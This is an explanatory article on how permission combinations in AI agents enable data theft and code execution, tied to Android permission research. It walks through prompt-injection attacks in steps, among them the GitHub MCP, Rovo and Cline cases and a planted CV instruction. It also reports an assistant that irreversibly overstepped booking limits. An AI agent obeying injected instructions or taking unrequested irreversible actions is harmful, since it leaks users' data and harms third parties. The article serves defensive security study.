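# Detecting dangerous combinations of individually harmless permissions in AI agents

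## What is a dangerous combination of permissions?

A combination of permissions is dangerous when each permission is reasonable alone but together they let someone steal data or run hostile code. For example, the abilities to read private files and to send messages are each useful, but a program with both can send the private files to a stranger. Security researchers studied such combinations in Android apps before the same problem appeared in AI agents, which often hold many permissions at once.

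An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by choosing and calling tools, which are functions such as reading a file or sending mail. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments (which file, which address). Ordinary software then runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. A permission allows an app, a tool or an agent to do one kind of thing.

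With conventional software, developers fix the order of the steps in advance, so a reviewer can read the program and work out where the data goes. An agent's model chooses the order during the task, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, warns that agents may chain tools in sequences that nobody anticipated. Mistakes also do more harm than they would in a chatbot, which only produces text, because an agent's bad output may become an email, a transaction or a change to a database, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out.

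### Skills, sessions and labels

Developers build some tools into an agent, and users connect others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking agents to tools written by other people. Users can also install skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that give an agent further abilities. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined skills from a public registry called ClawHub. They assume a runtime that does not isolate skills from one another, so the agent can use everything installed within the same session. They describe this as a common worst case, since some products do isolate skills or ask the user before each use.

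A session is one continuous run of an agent with a single shared context. The context is all the text the model receives: its standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far.

Tools are too numerous and varied to list individually in a policy, so reviewers attach capability labels to them, which are short tags for what a permission makes possible, such as "private data" or "outbound communication". Wang and colleagues use eight labels, including file read, outbound network access and the ability to start other programs. A policy can then define forbidden combinations, which are sets of labels that no agent may hold together. Along a data path, a source is where data enters the system, and a sink is where it leaves or takes effect.

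Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions hidden in content as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. A person would see the recruiter's request as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model receives both as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

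### An office agent with four tools

Suppose a company sets up an agent to help its office staff and gives it these tools:

| Tool | What it does | Capability label | Why a reviewer approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_files | Opens documents on the company drive | Private data | It changes nothing and sends nothing out |
| read_tickets | Opens support requests from customers | Untrusted content | It only reads, and tickets hold no company secrets |
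| send_mail | Sends email from the company's account | Outbound communication | It has no access to files and sends only the text it receives |
| run_code | Runs short scripts | Code execution | Staff need it for calculations, and the agent writes the scripts |

Untrusted content is any text or image reaching the agent that an attacker could have written. This includes support tickets, since anyone can file one. The reviewer's reasons are sound but limited. A cautious reviewer might hesitate over run_code, because a script can open files or network connections by itself if its environment allows it, but the leak described below doesn't require run_code.

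One morning an employee asks the agent to deal with the new tickets.

1. The agent calls read_tickets. One ticket complains about an invoice and then adds that the support assistant should send the current customer contracts to an address at the bottom, so that the sender can check the terms.
2. The model treats this as part of the job and calls read_files on the contracts. Their text enters the context.
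3. The agent calls send_mail with the contracts in the body and the stranger's address in the recipient field.

Each call was well formed, and the agent had permission to make it. The ticket and the company drive were both sources, since the ticket supplied the instruction and the drive supplied the data. The mail tool was the sink. Some writers use "source" only for the attacker's way of influencing the system, and in that sense only the ticket counts. The developer Simon Willison calls this three-part combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

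Attackers have made real products behave in much this way. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's note about a restructuring, but partway down it states that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails thoroughly. OpenAI adds that most attacks of this kind now fail because the model has been trained to refuse. This training makes a leak less likely, but the agent's permissions still allow one.

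### Why the whole session needs checking

The gap in the reviewer's method is easy to state exactly. Write Cap(t) for the set of capability labels that tool t carries, and let F be the forbidden combination {private data, untrusted content, outbound communication}. A review of each tool asks whether any single tool carries all of F:

F ⊆ Cap(t) for some tool t.

Each tool in the office agent carries one label and F has three, so the answer is no, four times over. A review of the session asks the same question about the union, the pooled labels of every tool the agent can call:

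F ⊆ Cap(read_files) ∪ Cap(read_tickets) ∪ Cap(send_mail) ∪ Cap(run_code).

The answer is now yes, because the reviewer is applying the same policy to the combination. Wang and colleagues give a similar example with two skills, a research assistant that only reads files and a helper that only uses the network. Their policy forbids file reading together with outbound network access, so each skill passes on its own but the pair fails.

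Risk depends on the union of the permissions because the tools share a context. The file tool and the mail tool in the example never communicate directly, and neither tool's code refers to the other. The model transfers the data when it reads the output of one and writes the input of the other, and it can do that for any two tools in the session. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project therefore treats risk as a property of the session and not of any one server. Its example is a tool called search_emails, whose safety depends on what else the agent has. The post also notes that client software may skip the confirmation step for tools that a trusted server marks as read-only. In the office agent, that would let two of the three tools in the leak run without confirmation.

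Reviewing tools one at a time is still useful, because some tools carry several labels. Willison cites an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public issues (which strangers can write), read private repositories and publish changes, so it held the whole combination by itself. Labelling that server correctly would have exposed the problem. Real labels are also less clear-cut than those in the office example. The company drive may well contain a document that a supplier wrote, in which case read_files also brings in untrusted content.

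Stricter checks on each call would help, but they would not be enough. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three widely used toolkits for building agents. All three control which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the operator has approved the values in a call, such as an account number. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the mail to the stranger. But *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that such a list would let through. An agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises the two together and emails the summary to a distribution list. Every call is authorised, including the recipient, but the email still sends out salary figures meant for internal use, because checking a call more closely does not reveal where its contents came from.

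The problem can get worse over time because a new tool can add labels to the union but never removes any. An agent that passed review in January can fail in June even if nobody changed the tools it already had. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictional purchasing agent whose owners evaluated its permissions only when they first deployed it. In this example, an attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can modify contracts and approve payments.

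### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers called the underlying weakness the "confused deputy" decades before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave the company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, permission to write any file in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write any file in that directory.

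A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. In Hardy's account, the compiler drew some authority from the user who ran it and some from its licence, and it could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence, which makes the story an early case of two harmless permissions becoming dangerous together. Hardy also considers having the compiler reject the billing file's name, but objects that other sensitive files exist and that somebody would have to change the compiler whenever new ones appeared.

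Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with operating-system capabilities, which are unrelated to capability labels. Each capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user supplies a capability for the debugging output, and a user with no right to write to the billing file cannot supply one for that file.

The office agent is a deputy of the same kind. It holds the company's authority over files and mail, and the stranger, who has no such authority, uses the ticket to get the agent to exercise it for them. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. A language model mixes the employer's request and the stranger's ticket in one context, with no obvious place to attach separate authorities. David C calls such models "inherently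 confusable" for this reason, and advises designers to limit what a confused agent can do instead of counting on it never being confused.

### Attackers, bad components and honest mistakes

A malicious component can also set off the combination, without a ticket. Willison relays the example of a tool that looks safe when the user approves it but a week later is sending the user's access keys to an attacker. In the office agent, an update to send_mail could copy every outgoing message to the tool's author. The model itself can be the malicious component if someone has tampered with its training so that a trigger phrase makes it take an action they chose.

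An agent can also cause harm by mistake. The salary summary needed no attacker, only a routine request and a model that did not keep track of which figures were confidential. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an assistant asked to book gym classes. Without being told to, it made bookings further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, a removal it could not undo. No data leaked, and the report is not specifically about a combination of permissions.

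These causes are hard to tell apart when the agent makes a tool call. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the same check should apply whether a call comes from a tampered model or an injected instruction, since both arrive as a proposed action with particular values. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, likewise defines the weakness by the damaging actions it permits, whatever made the model malfunction. This is a good reason to control combinations, because a filter for suspicious text in tickets does nothing about a bad update or a careless summary.

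However, these causes do not all need the same labels. The stranger's attack needs untrusted content, but the salary leak needed only private data and outbound communication. A policy that forbids only the combination of all three would approve an agent with read_files and send_mail, even though that agent can still mail the wrong document to the wrong people.

### Holding, using and harming

An agent holds a combination of permissions when its session contains all the labels in that combination. Anyone with an accurate inventory can check this before the agent runs. The agent uses the combination when it issues calls that join those permissions. This causes harm only if the calls take effect and someone had reason to prevent that effect. For example, an agent that mails a contract to the client who signed it uses private data and outbound communication together, but does so harmlessly as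 part of its job.

Studies of agents measure different stages between holding a dangerous combination of permissions and using it, and their figures can't be converted into one another. Wang and colleagues write that "[c]apability union does not imply execution", meaning that an agent with a combination of capabilities won't necessarily use it. They gave three Claude models the same pairs of skills, which together allowed an agent to download, save and run a program, and directly asked each model to do so. In nine trials per model, Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence every time and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Opus 4.7 issued the download command in eight trials but never issued the command to run the program.

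Even in the trials that Haiku "failed", the researchers recorded only the commands it issued and did not check whether any program arrived or ran. Mellafe Zuvic shows that an agent can use a dangerous combination without causing harm. In a simulated payment service, two models that had read a fraudulent business message attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials. A check between the models and the payment tool compared the destination account with a list the operator had written in advance, and refused every attempt.

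## Which combinations cause harm, and how?

Four combinations of permissions recur in reports of attacks on agents. Each permission does a separate part of the work:

| Combination | What each permission contributes | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Private data, untrusted content, outbound communication | Private data gives the attacker something to steal, untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the model, and outbound communication gets the data out | Data theft |
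| Network access, file writing, code execution | The network fetches a program, file writing saves it, and code execution starts it | An attacker's program runs inside the system |
| File writing, code execution | File writing plants something that will run later, and code execution runs it | A lasting foothold, which survives the end of the session |
| Credentials, network access | Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) prove an identity, and the network reaches a service that accepts them or a stranger who wants them | Someone acts in the owner's name |

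Only the data-theft row lists untrusted content, but the other combinations also need an attacker, a bad component or a mistake to cause harm. Longer lists exist, including the ten patterns in Wang and colleagues' SkillReact.

### Stealing data

Willison described the data-theft combination, the lethal trifecta, in June 2025. One of its three parts, untrusted content, lets strangers address the model but, unlike the other two, gives the agent no power to act. A reviewer who looks for powerful tools will therefore tend to approve a web reader or a ticket reader, as the reviewer of the office agent did.

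Outbound communication is also easy to miss, because it includes more than obvious cases such as sending mail. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image. A link that the user clicks can do the same. The stolen text is included in the web address, so whoever runs the server can read it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found leaks of this general kind, and notes that the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out. Vendors can't do this for users who combine tools from different makers.

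A single tool can provide the whole combination. An email tool usually does, because strangers can send messages to the inbox, the inbox contains private messages, and the tool can send mail. Willison's example is a message that asks the assistant to forward the user's password reset emails to an attacker and then delete them.

### The GitHub server

The GitHub server from the previous section also held all three permissions. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the first-hand account, from a company that sells security tools for agents. On GitHub, a repository is a project's store of code. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code. The researchers set up a user with one public repository, containing a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The attack then ran as follows:

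1. The attacker files an issue on the game's repository with instructions for the agent in it.
2. The user asks the agent, which runs on the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. Permission to read public issues brings the attacker's text into the context (untrusted content).
3. The agent follows the instructions and reads the user's private repositories (private data).
4. The agent opens a pull request on the game's repository and includes what it found (outbound communication).

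The repository was public, so anyone could read the pull request, which gave the names of private repositories, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America. A reviewer might have labelled the last permission "edits code" without recognising that, in a public repository, it also allows communication.

The server's code had no bug, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem with a server patch. The company recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs and allowing only one repository per session. Its sample rule compares the repository named in each call with the one in earlier calls and blocks the call if they differ. This would have stopped step 3, but it would also block any legitimate task that needs two repositories.

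In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a narrower check to its hosted server. It scans tool calls to public repositories and blocks those containing an exposed secret, such as an access key, unless the user chooses to proceed. The check probably would not have blocked the leak in the demonstration, because a salary isn't that kind of secret.

The same combination later appeared in another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows. *GitLost*, Levi's report for Noma Security, describes how a crafted public issue could make the product's agents leak data from an organisation's private repositories. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents could read every repository in the organisation and posted the data as public comments. Noma disclosed the flaw in July 2026, and Cross knew of no confirmed use of it by real attackers.

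### Atlassian's Rovo

A 2026 case shows how an administrator can believe that outbound communication is off when it isn't. Rovo is an agent that works across Atlassian's business software, including Jira (task tickets) and Confluence (documents). PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo can access private data because it has permission to search Jira and Confluence. Hidden instructions in the guide get Rovo to append that data to a web address on the attacker's site and open the address, and the attacker's server logs the request. Rovo doesn't ask for approval, and a user who returns to the chat sees only suggested ticket updates.

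The outlet was a tool for opening web pages, which most people would think of as a way to read. Atlassian lets administrators switch off web search for a whole organisation, but that setting did not disable the page-opening tool, so the attack still worked.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May and published its findings more than two months later, when Rovo was still vulnerable. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Atlassian fixed a flaw that let a single crafted link make Rovo leak company data. PromptArmor's attack began with an uploaded file instead of a link, so the fix may not have stopped it.

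### Running programs, staying in and borrowing an identity

An attacker who gets an agent to download, save and run a program no longer depends on the model, which may refuse a suspicious tool call but does not control what a program does after it starts. The program runs with whatever authority the agent's environment has. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security programme in which a clean-looking repository could lead the coding agent Claude Code to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the user's machine.

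The permissions to download, save and run a program often come in one tool. Many coding agents have a shell tool, which runs typed commands on the operating system, and a single command can do all three. Labeling these permissions separately is useful only when each tool is limited to a narrow range of actions.

File writing and code execution also let an attacker keep running code after the session ends. The agent writes a file that something else will run later, such as a script that starts with the computer. The file remains even if the owner closes the session or removes the agent. A check that covers only one session may detect the file being written but miss it being run later.

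An agent's memory can serve the same purpose without code execution, because a later session reads the planted text as context. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* (August 2026) reports that the security company Varonis used malicious links and poisoned memory to make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

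Credentials are private data that also grant permissions. An agent that can read a key and reach the network can use the key or send it to someone else, who can then do things the agent's owner never allowed the agent to do. In Willison's email example, the password reset messages matter because they give access to other accounts.

The owner has to revoke stolen credentials as well as fix the vulnerability. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance revoked credentials linked to the affected engineers and rebuilt systems after attackers used an internal AI tool in a $6.3 billion theft from the company.

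### The Cline issue title

An attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, joined all of these combinations. In December 2025 Cline's maintainers set up an agent to sort new issues on the project's GitHub page. It could run shell commands, write files and fetch web pages, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection* (2026), describes how one issue could lead to a malicious release of Cline:

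1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper package. The maintainers' setup copies the title straight into the model's instructions (untrusted content).
2. The agent runs the installation command. The command downloads the package, saves it and starts a script inside it, which the model never reads (network access, file writing, code execution).
3. The script plants altered files in a shared cache, a store of files that GitHub's automated jobs reuse to save time (file writing).
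4. That night, the job that publishes Cline's test releases loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code (code execution).
5. This job holds the tokens for publishing Cline, and the attacker's code sends them out (credentials, network access).

The tokens for test releases could also publish the normal releases that most users install. Khan tried the first steps on a copy of the project, and the agent ran the planted command in every attempt. Khan notes that none of the techniques was new. The agent gave strangers an easy way into the release system. Getting in had previously required a code contribution or a maintainer's account.

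Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without getting a substantive reply, and made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent, stopped its release jobs from using the cache and replaced its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program, so an exposed token still worked. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of the program that also installed a separate agent called OpenClaw on users' machines. Cline withdrew that version about eight hours later and revoked the right token.

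The figure of about 4,000 in a security vendor's article, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, counts downloads, and one machine can account for several. Khan was not sure that the thief had got in through the issue-sorting agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* later concluded that the thief had found Khan's test before Khan published it, and had used the same prompt injection to steal the token.

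### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta describes data theft, so it has little to say about a malicious software release. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published that October, covers more kinds of harm. It defines three properties:

- **A:** "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs", for example emails from strangers or web pages.
- **B:** "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data", which includes company secrets, source code and the settings of live systems.
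- **C:** "An agent can change state or communicate externally". State is whatever a system stores, so changing it includes editing a file, deleting a record or making a booking.

An agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session, until researchers find a reliable way for agents to detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, Meta requires at a minimum supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

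The word "or" in B and C is what widens the trifecta. Each property covers two things, so the rule forbids four narrower combinations, all of which include untrusted content. Private data with external communication is Willison's trifecta, and the office agent can illustrate the other three:

- Private data with a change of state: if the agent could edit documents, a ticket could get it to alter the payment terms in a contract.
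- A sensitive system with a change of state: if the agent could manage customer accounts, a ticket could get it to delete them.
- A sensitive system with external communication: the company's mail account is a sensitive system, and a ticket could get the agent to send fraudulent invoices from it without opening a single private document.

Meta's example is an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads a user's mail and sends replies, and so has all three properties. Its designers could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders. They could remove B by running it in a test environment with no sensitive data. They could also restrict C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows some agents to switch between such configurations during a session.

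The rule does not depend on the model noticing an attack, because designers can enforce each restriction with ordinary software. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, praised it partly for this reason and discussed it alongside a test of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In the developers' own tests, attacks almost never succeeded against most of these defences. A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then tuned attacks to each defence, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers in a 500-person competition defeated every defence they faced.

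### Is an agent with two properties safe?

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison welcomed the inclusion of state changes but soon objected that an agent which reads untrusted input (A) and can change state (C) may do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. He also saw that an exception for this pair would complicate the rule.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system. An agent without B can write and communicate freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox (an environment isolated from live systems). Meta also changed the label in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

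Ayzenberg's reply keeps the rule valid by defining B very broadly. If every system an attacker could use to cause serious harm counts as sensitive, then an agent without B cannot cause serious harm, almost by definition. The hard part is then deciding which systems are sensitive.

A reviewer could have gotten this wrong with Cline's agent. Its maintainers had restricted its access to GitHub, and the only secret it could reach directly was a key for the AI model. A reviewer who thought the key unimportant could have recorded A and C and approved the agent. The cache looked like a way to speed up routine jobs, and Khan notes that any automated job on GitHub can write to it, even one that doesn't use caching. The cache was sensitive because a release job would later run files from it, but that job did not appear in the agent's list of tools.

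Memory raises a similar problem. A security blogger, in notes also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, and considers this question crucial for agents that keep notes between sessions. The attack on Copilot is a reason to include it. If internal state is left out, an agent with A and B could save a planted instruction in one session and act on it in a later session with B and C, even though each session would be counted as having only two properties.

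The other pairs have gaps too. An agent with A and B should have no way to send data out, but it can sometimes do so through the chat window. PromptArmor found that Rovo also displays images from web addresses that the model writes in its answers, and loading such an image sends a request to the address. A reviewer who counted only Rovo's tools would miss this. Untrusted content can also get the agent to give its user false information. Meta lists this among the less serious results of prompt injection that the rule does not prevent.

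An agent with B and C should receive no text from attackers, but it can still make mistakes like the salary leak. Meta says the rule does not protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. It calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the permissions it needs.

Meta's fallback for agents that need all three properties is human approval, but Meta cautions that a user may blindly confirm a warning. In the GitHub demonstration, the application running the agent asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking what the agent does.

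## What did Android researchers learn from banning permission combinations?

Researchers could test rules against permission combinations early on Android, because every app comes with a list of the permissions it wants. The list is in the manifest, a file inside the app's package that describes the app to the operating system. Yerima, Sezer and McWilliams (2014), in *Analysis of Bayesian Classification based Approaches for Android Malware Detection*, give the example of an app that reads the phone's contacts. Its manifest must contain this declaration:

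`<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.READ_CONTACTS">`

If an app attempts a protected operation without having declared the permission for it, Android stops it with an error. Up to version 5.1, Android granted permissions at installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or go without the app. A checker could therefore see what an app would be allowed to do before any of its code ran. Android also runs each app under its own user identity, so a single app was a natural unit to check, much as a session is for an agent.

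### Kirin's nine rules

William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel built Kirin, a checker for Android apps, and described it in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (2009). When an app is being installed, Kirin compares its manifest with a short list of forbidden permission combinations. If the app requests one of them, the installer can reject it or warn the user.

The researchers derived their rules in five steps. For an app that eavesdrops on phone calls, the steps work like this:

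1. Identify something worth protecting, in this case the sound that the microphone picks up.
2. Work out how the phone and its apps normally use it. Android notifies apps that have the phone-state permission when a call comes in, and apps with the audio permission can record.
3. Decide what could go wrong. Calls should stay private, but an app could wait for one, record it and upload the recording.
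4. State a security requirement: no app may detect a call, record audio and send it out.
5. Adapt the requirement to what the checker can enforce. Kirin sees only the manifest, so the rule forbids any app from holding the phone-state, audio-recording and internet permissions together.

The last step replaces a ban on behaviour with a ban on holding permissions, which is easier to check but broader. The published list has nine rules:

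| Rule | What an app may not have | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permission to set up debugging of other apps | Tampering with another app |
| 2 | Phone state, audio recording, internet | Recording incoming calls |
| 3 | Processing of outgoing calls, audio recording, internet | Recording outgoing calls |
| 4 | Precise location, internet, starting when the phone starts | Tracking the user |
| 5 | Approximate location, internet, starting when the phone starts | Tracking the user |
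| 6 | Receiving and writing text messages | Hiding or altering incoming messages |
| 7 | Sending and writing text messages | Sending messages and hiding the evidence |
| 8 | Installing and uninstalling shortcuts | Swapping a trusted icon for a fake one |
| 9 | Permission to set default apps, plus a declaration that the app handles requests to make calls | Taking over the phone's dialler |

Only rules 6 to 8 are pairs of permissions, although people often describe this approach as banning dangerous pairs. Rules 2 to 5 each combine three permissions, and shortening them would make them much less useful. Without the phone state permission, rule 2 would forbid every app that records audio and uses the internet, including those for voice messages and video calls. Without the permission to start with the phone, rule 4 would forbid most maps and weather apps.

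Requiring the third permission, which lets an app start with the phone, also leaves a gap. An app without it can still steal the user's location by sending it out whenever the user opens the app. Rule 4 catches apps that track people continuously in the background, but it misses ones that send the location only when opened, because banning those permissions alone would also block map apps.

### Ten apps out of 311

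The researchers ran Kirin on 311 popular apps from the official Android Market, and ten broke a rule. *When the Guard failed the Droid* (Berger, Hajaj and Dvir, 2020) reports that the Kirin team judged five of these potentially malicious. The other five held a dangerous combination of permissions but, judging by their descriptions, had a reasonable need for it.

The team concluded that about 1.6% of apps would need the user's attention, but that figure counts only the five suspicious apps. All ten flagged apps make up 3.2%, which is the better measure of how often Kirin would interrupt people, because Kirin could not tell the suspicious apps from the other five. The researchers did that themselves by reading what each app was for.

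Even 3.2% is a light burden, but the test could not measure how much malware Kirin would catch because it used popular apps instead of known malware. Yerima and colleagues date the discovery of the first Android malware to August 2010, after Kirin's publication. *Identification of Significant Permissions for Efficient Android Malware Detection* (Rathore, Sahay and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 study that applied Kirin's rules to a standard malware collection and caught 94.29% of the malware. That figure, called recall, does not account for false alarms.

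Berger and colleagues object that Kirin's rules are fixed and cover only a few permissions, so new malware can easily avoid them. Somebody would have to repeat the five steps for each new threat to keep the rules current.

### Learning the combinations from malware

Later researchers tried to automate this work by counting which permissions malicious apps request together. Liang and Du (2014), in *Permission-Combination-based Scheme for Android Mobile Malware Detection*, built Droid Detective, a tool that learns sets of one to six permissions. They took 1,260 malicious apps from 49 families (groups of related malware) from other researchers' published collection and gathered 741 harmless apps from Google's market.

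For each family with at least ten samples, Droid Detective takes the 20 most common combinations of a given size. It then calculates

D = F_m − F_b,

where F_m is the share of apps in the family that request the combination and F_b is the share of harmless apps that do. A combination becomes a rule if D is at least 90 percentage points. The final list pools the rules from all the families, and an app that matches any of them counts as malware.

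Liang and Du learned the rules from 190 malicious and 340 harmless apps, then tested them on 980 malicious and 401 harmless ones:

| Permissions in each rule | Malware detected | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.63% | 50.62% |
| 2 | 95.82% | 55.89% |
| 3 | 94.39% | 44.64% |
| 4 | 94.49% | 38.65% |
| 5 | 90.51% | 38.90% |
| 6 | 83.57% | 12.47% |

Banning pairs of permissions caught nearly all the malware but also flagged about 224 of the 401 harmless apps. Banning sets of six flagged only about 50 harmless apps but missed one malicious app in six. The two figures in the paper's summary, a detection rate of up to 96% and correct recognition of up to 88% of harmless apps, come from rules of different sizes, and no single setting achieved both.

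Longer rules reduce false alarms because an app must have more permissions to match, but the choice of permissions also matters. One set of five, which included internet access, phone state and file storage but no text-message permissions, appeared in 44.68% of the malware and 37.92% of the harmless apps, so it barely separated them. Another set of five, which included reading and writing text messages, appeared in 49.52% of the malware and only 3.1% of the harmless apps.

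Text messages were such a strong clue because criminals at the time often made money by using them to sign users up for premium services, as 571 of the 1,260 apps in the same malware collection did. A rule learned from these apps may therefore work poorly on malware that makes money in another way.

Some learned rules do not describe an attack. For a malware family called Geinimi, Droid Detective learned to flag apps that can use the internet, change the wallpaper and write to the browser's history and bookmarks. Changing the wallpaper probably has little to do with the harm, but apps in that family requested permission to do it. Reviewers can examine the reason behind a Kirin rule, whereas a learned rule may only reflect what one group of malware authors happened to request.

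### Scoring pairs instead of banning them

A detector can also weigh all of an app's permission pairs together, so that no single pair is enough to flag the app as malicious. *PermPair* (2020) does this with two graphs, one for malicious apps and one for harmless apps. Each point in a graph is a permission, and a line joins two permissions that appear in the same app. Berger and colleagues explain that the line's weight goes up by one for every app in the training data that requests both.

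To classify a new app, PermPair adds up the weights of the app's permission pairs in each graph and chooses the graph with the higher total. A common pair, such as internet access and network state, can count towards both totals. *PermPair* reports labelling 95.44% of all apps correctly, counting both malicious and harmless ones.

The method struggles with apps that request few permissions. PermPair misclassified apps with only one or two, which have at most one pair to check. *Detecting Malware by Analyzing App Permissions on Android Platform* (Ehsan, Catal and Mishra, 2022), a review of permission-based detectors, also describes one that wrongly flagged several safe social-media apps because they held dangerous pairs. Social-media apps have ordinary reasons to combine access to contacts, cameras and the internet.

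Ordinary classifiers can do about as well without an explicit list of combinations. Rathore and colleagues trained one on the permissions of 5,560 malicious and 5,721 harmless apps and reached 94% accuracy. With only 16 of the 197 permissions they had listed, accuracy was still 93.3%.

These scores partly depend on how alike the apps in a dataset are. *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021) tested a permission-based classifier that detected 94.1% of malware and flagged 5.0% of harmless apps. When the researchers removed apps that closely resembled others, detection fell to 82.6%, while false alarms stayed at about 5%. The classifier had detected more malware in the full dataset because some of it was nearly identical to malware it had been trained on.

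The number of permissions an app requests doesn't reliably show whether it is malicious either. In a collection of a million apps that Rathore and colleagues cite, malicious apps averaged 12.99 permissions and harmless ones 4.5. But among the 29,222 apps in *Towards a threat assessment framework for apps collusion*, malicious apps averaged 12.38 and harmless ones 12.77.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025) argues that malware authors now request fewer permissions to avoid detection, but its figures for the precise-location permission don't support this. The number of malicious apps with that permission fell from 101 in 2019 to 31 in 2023, while the number of malicious apps with usable permission data fell from 110 to 33. The share with the permission therefore rose slightly, from 92% to 94%.

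### Why most flagged apps can be harmless

A classifier that does well in a test can still produce mostly false alarms in an app store, because malware is much rarer there than in the test data. Rathore and colleagues tested on nearly equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. *Anomaly Score Augmented Random Forest* notes that public permission datasets usually contain extra malware so that classifiers have enough examples to learn from.

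Suppose a store receives 100,000 new apps and 1% of them are malicious. The store uses the classifier that detected 94.1% of malware and flagged 5.0% of harmless apps.

- Of the 1,000 malicious apps, it flags 941 and misses 59.
- Of the 99,000 harmless apps, it flags 4,950.

The store now has 5,891 flagged apps, and 84% of them are harmless. With equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, the same classifier would have been right about 95% of the apps it flagged. In general, if p is the share of apps that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged apps that are malicious is

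pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Droid Detective's rules do worse in the same imaginary store:

| Detector | Malicious apps flagged | Harmless apps flagged | Malicious share of flagged apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droid Detective, pairs | 958 | 55,331 | 1.7% |
| Droid Detective, sets of six | 836 | 12,345 | 6.3% |
| Permission classifier | 941 | 4,950 | 16.0% |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of new apps are malicious. If 10% were, about two-thirds of the apps the permission classifier flagged would be malicious. At 1%, the classifier's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below about 0.95% for most flagged apps to be malicious.

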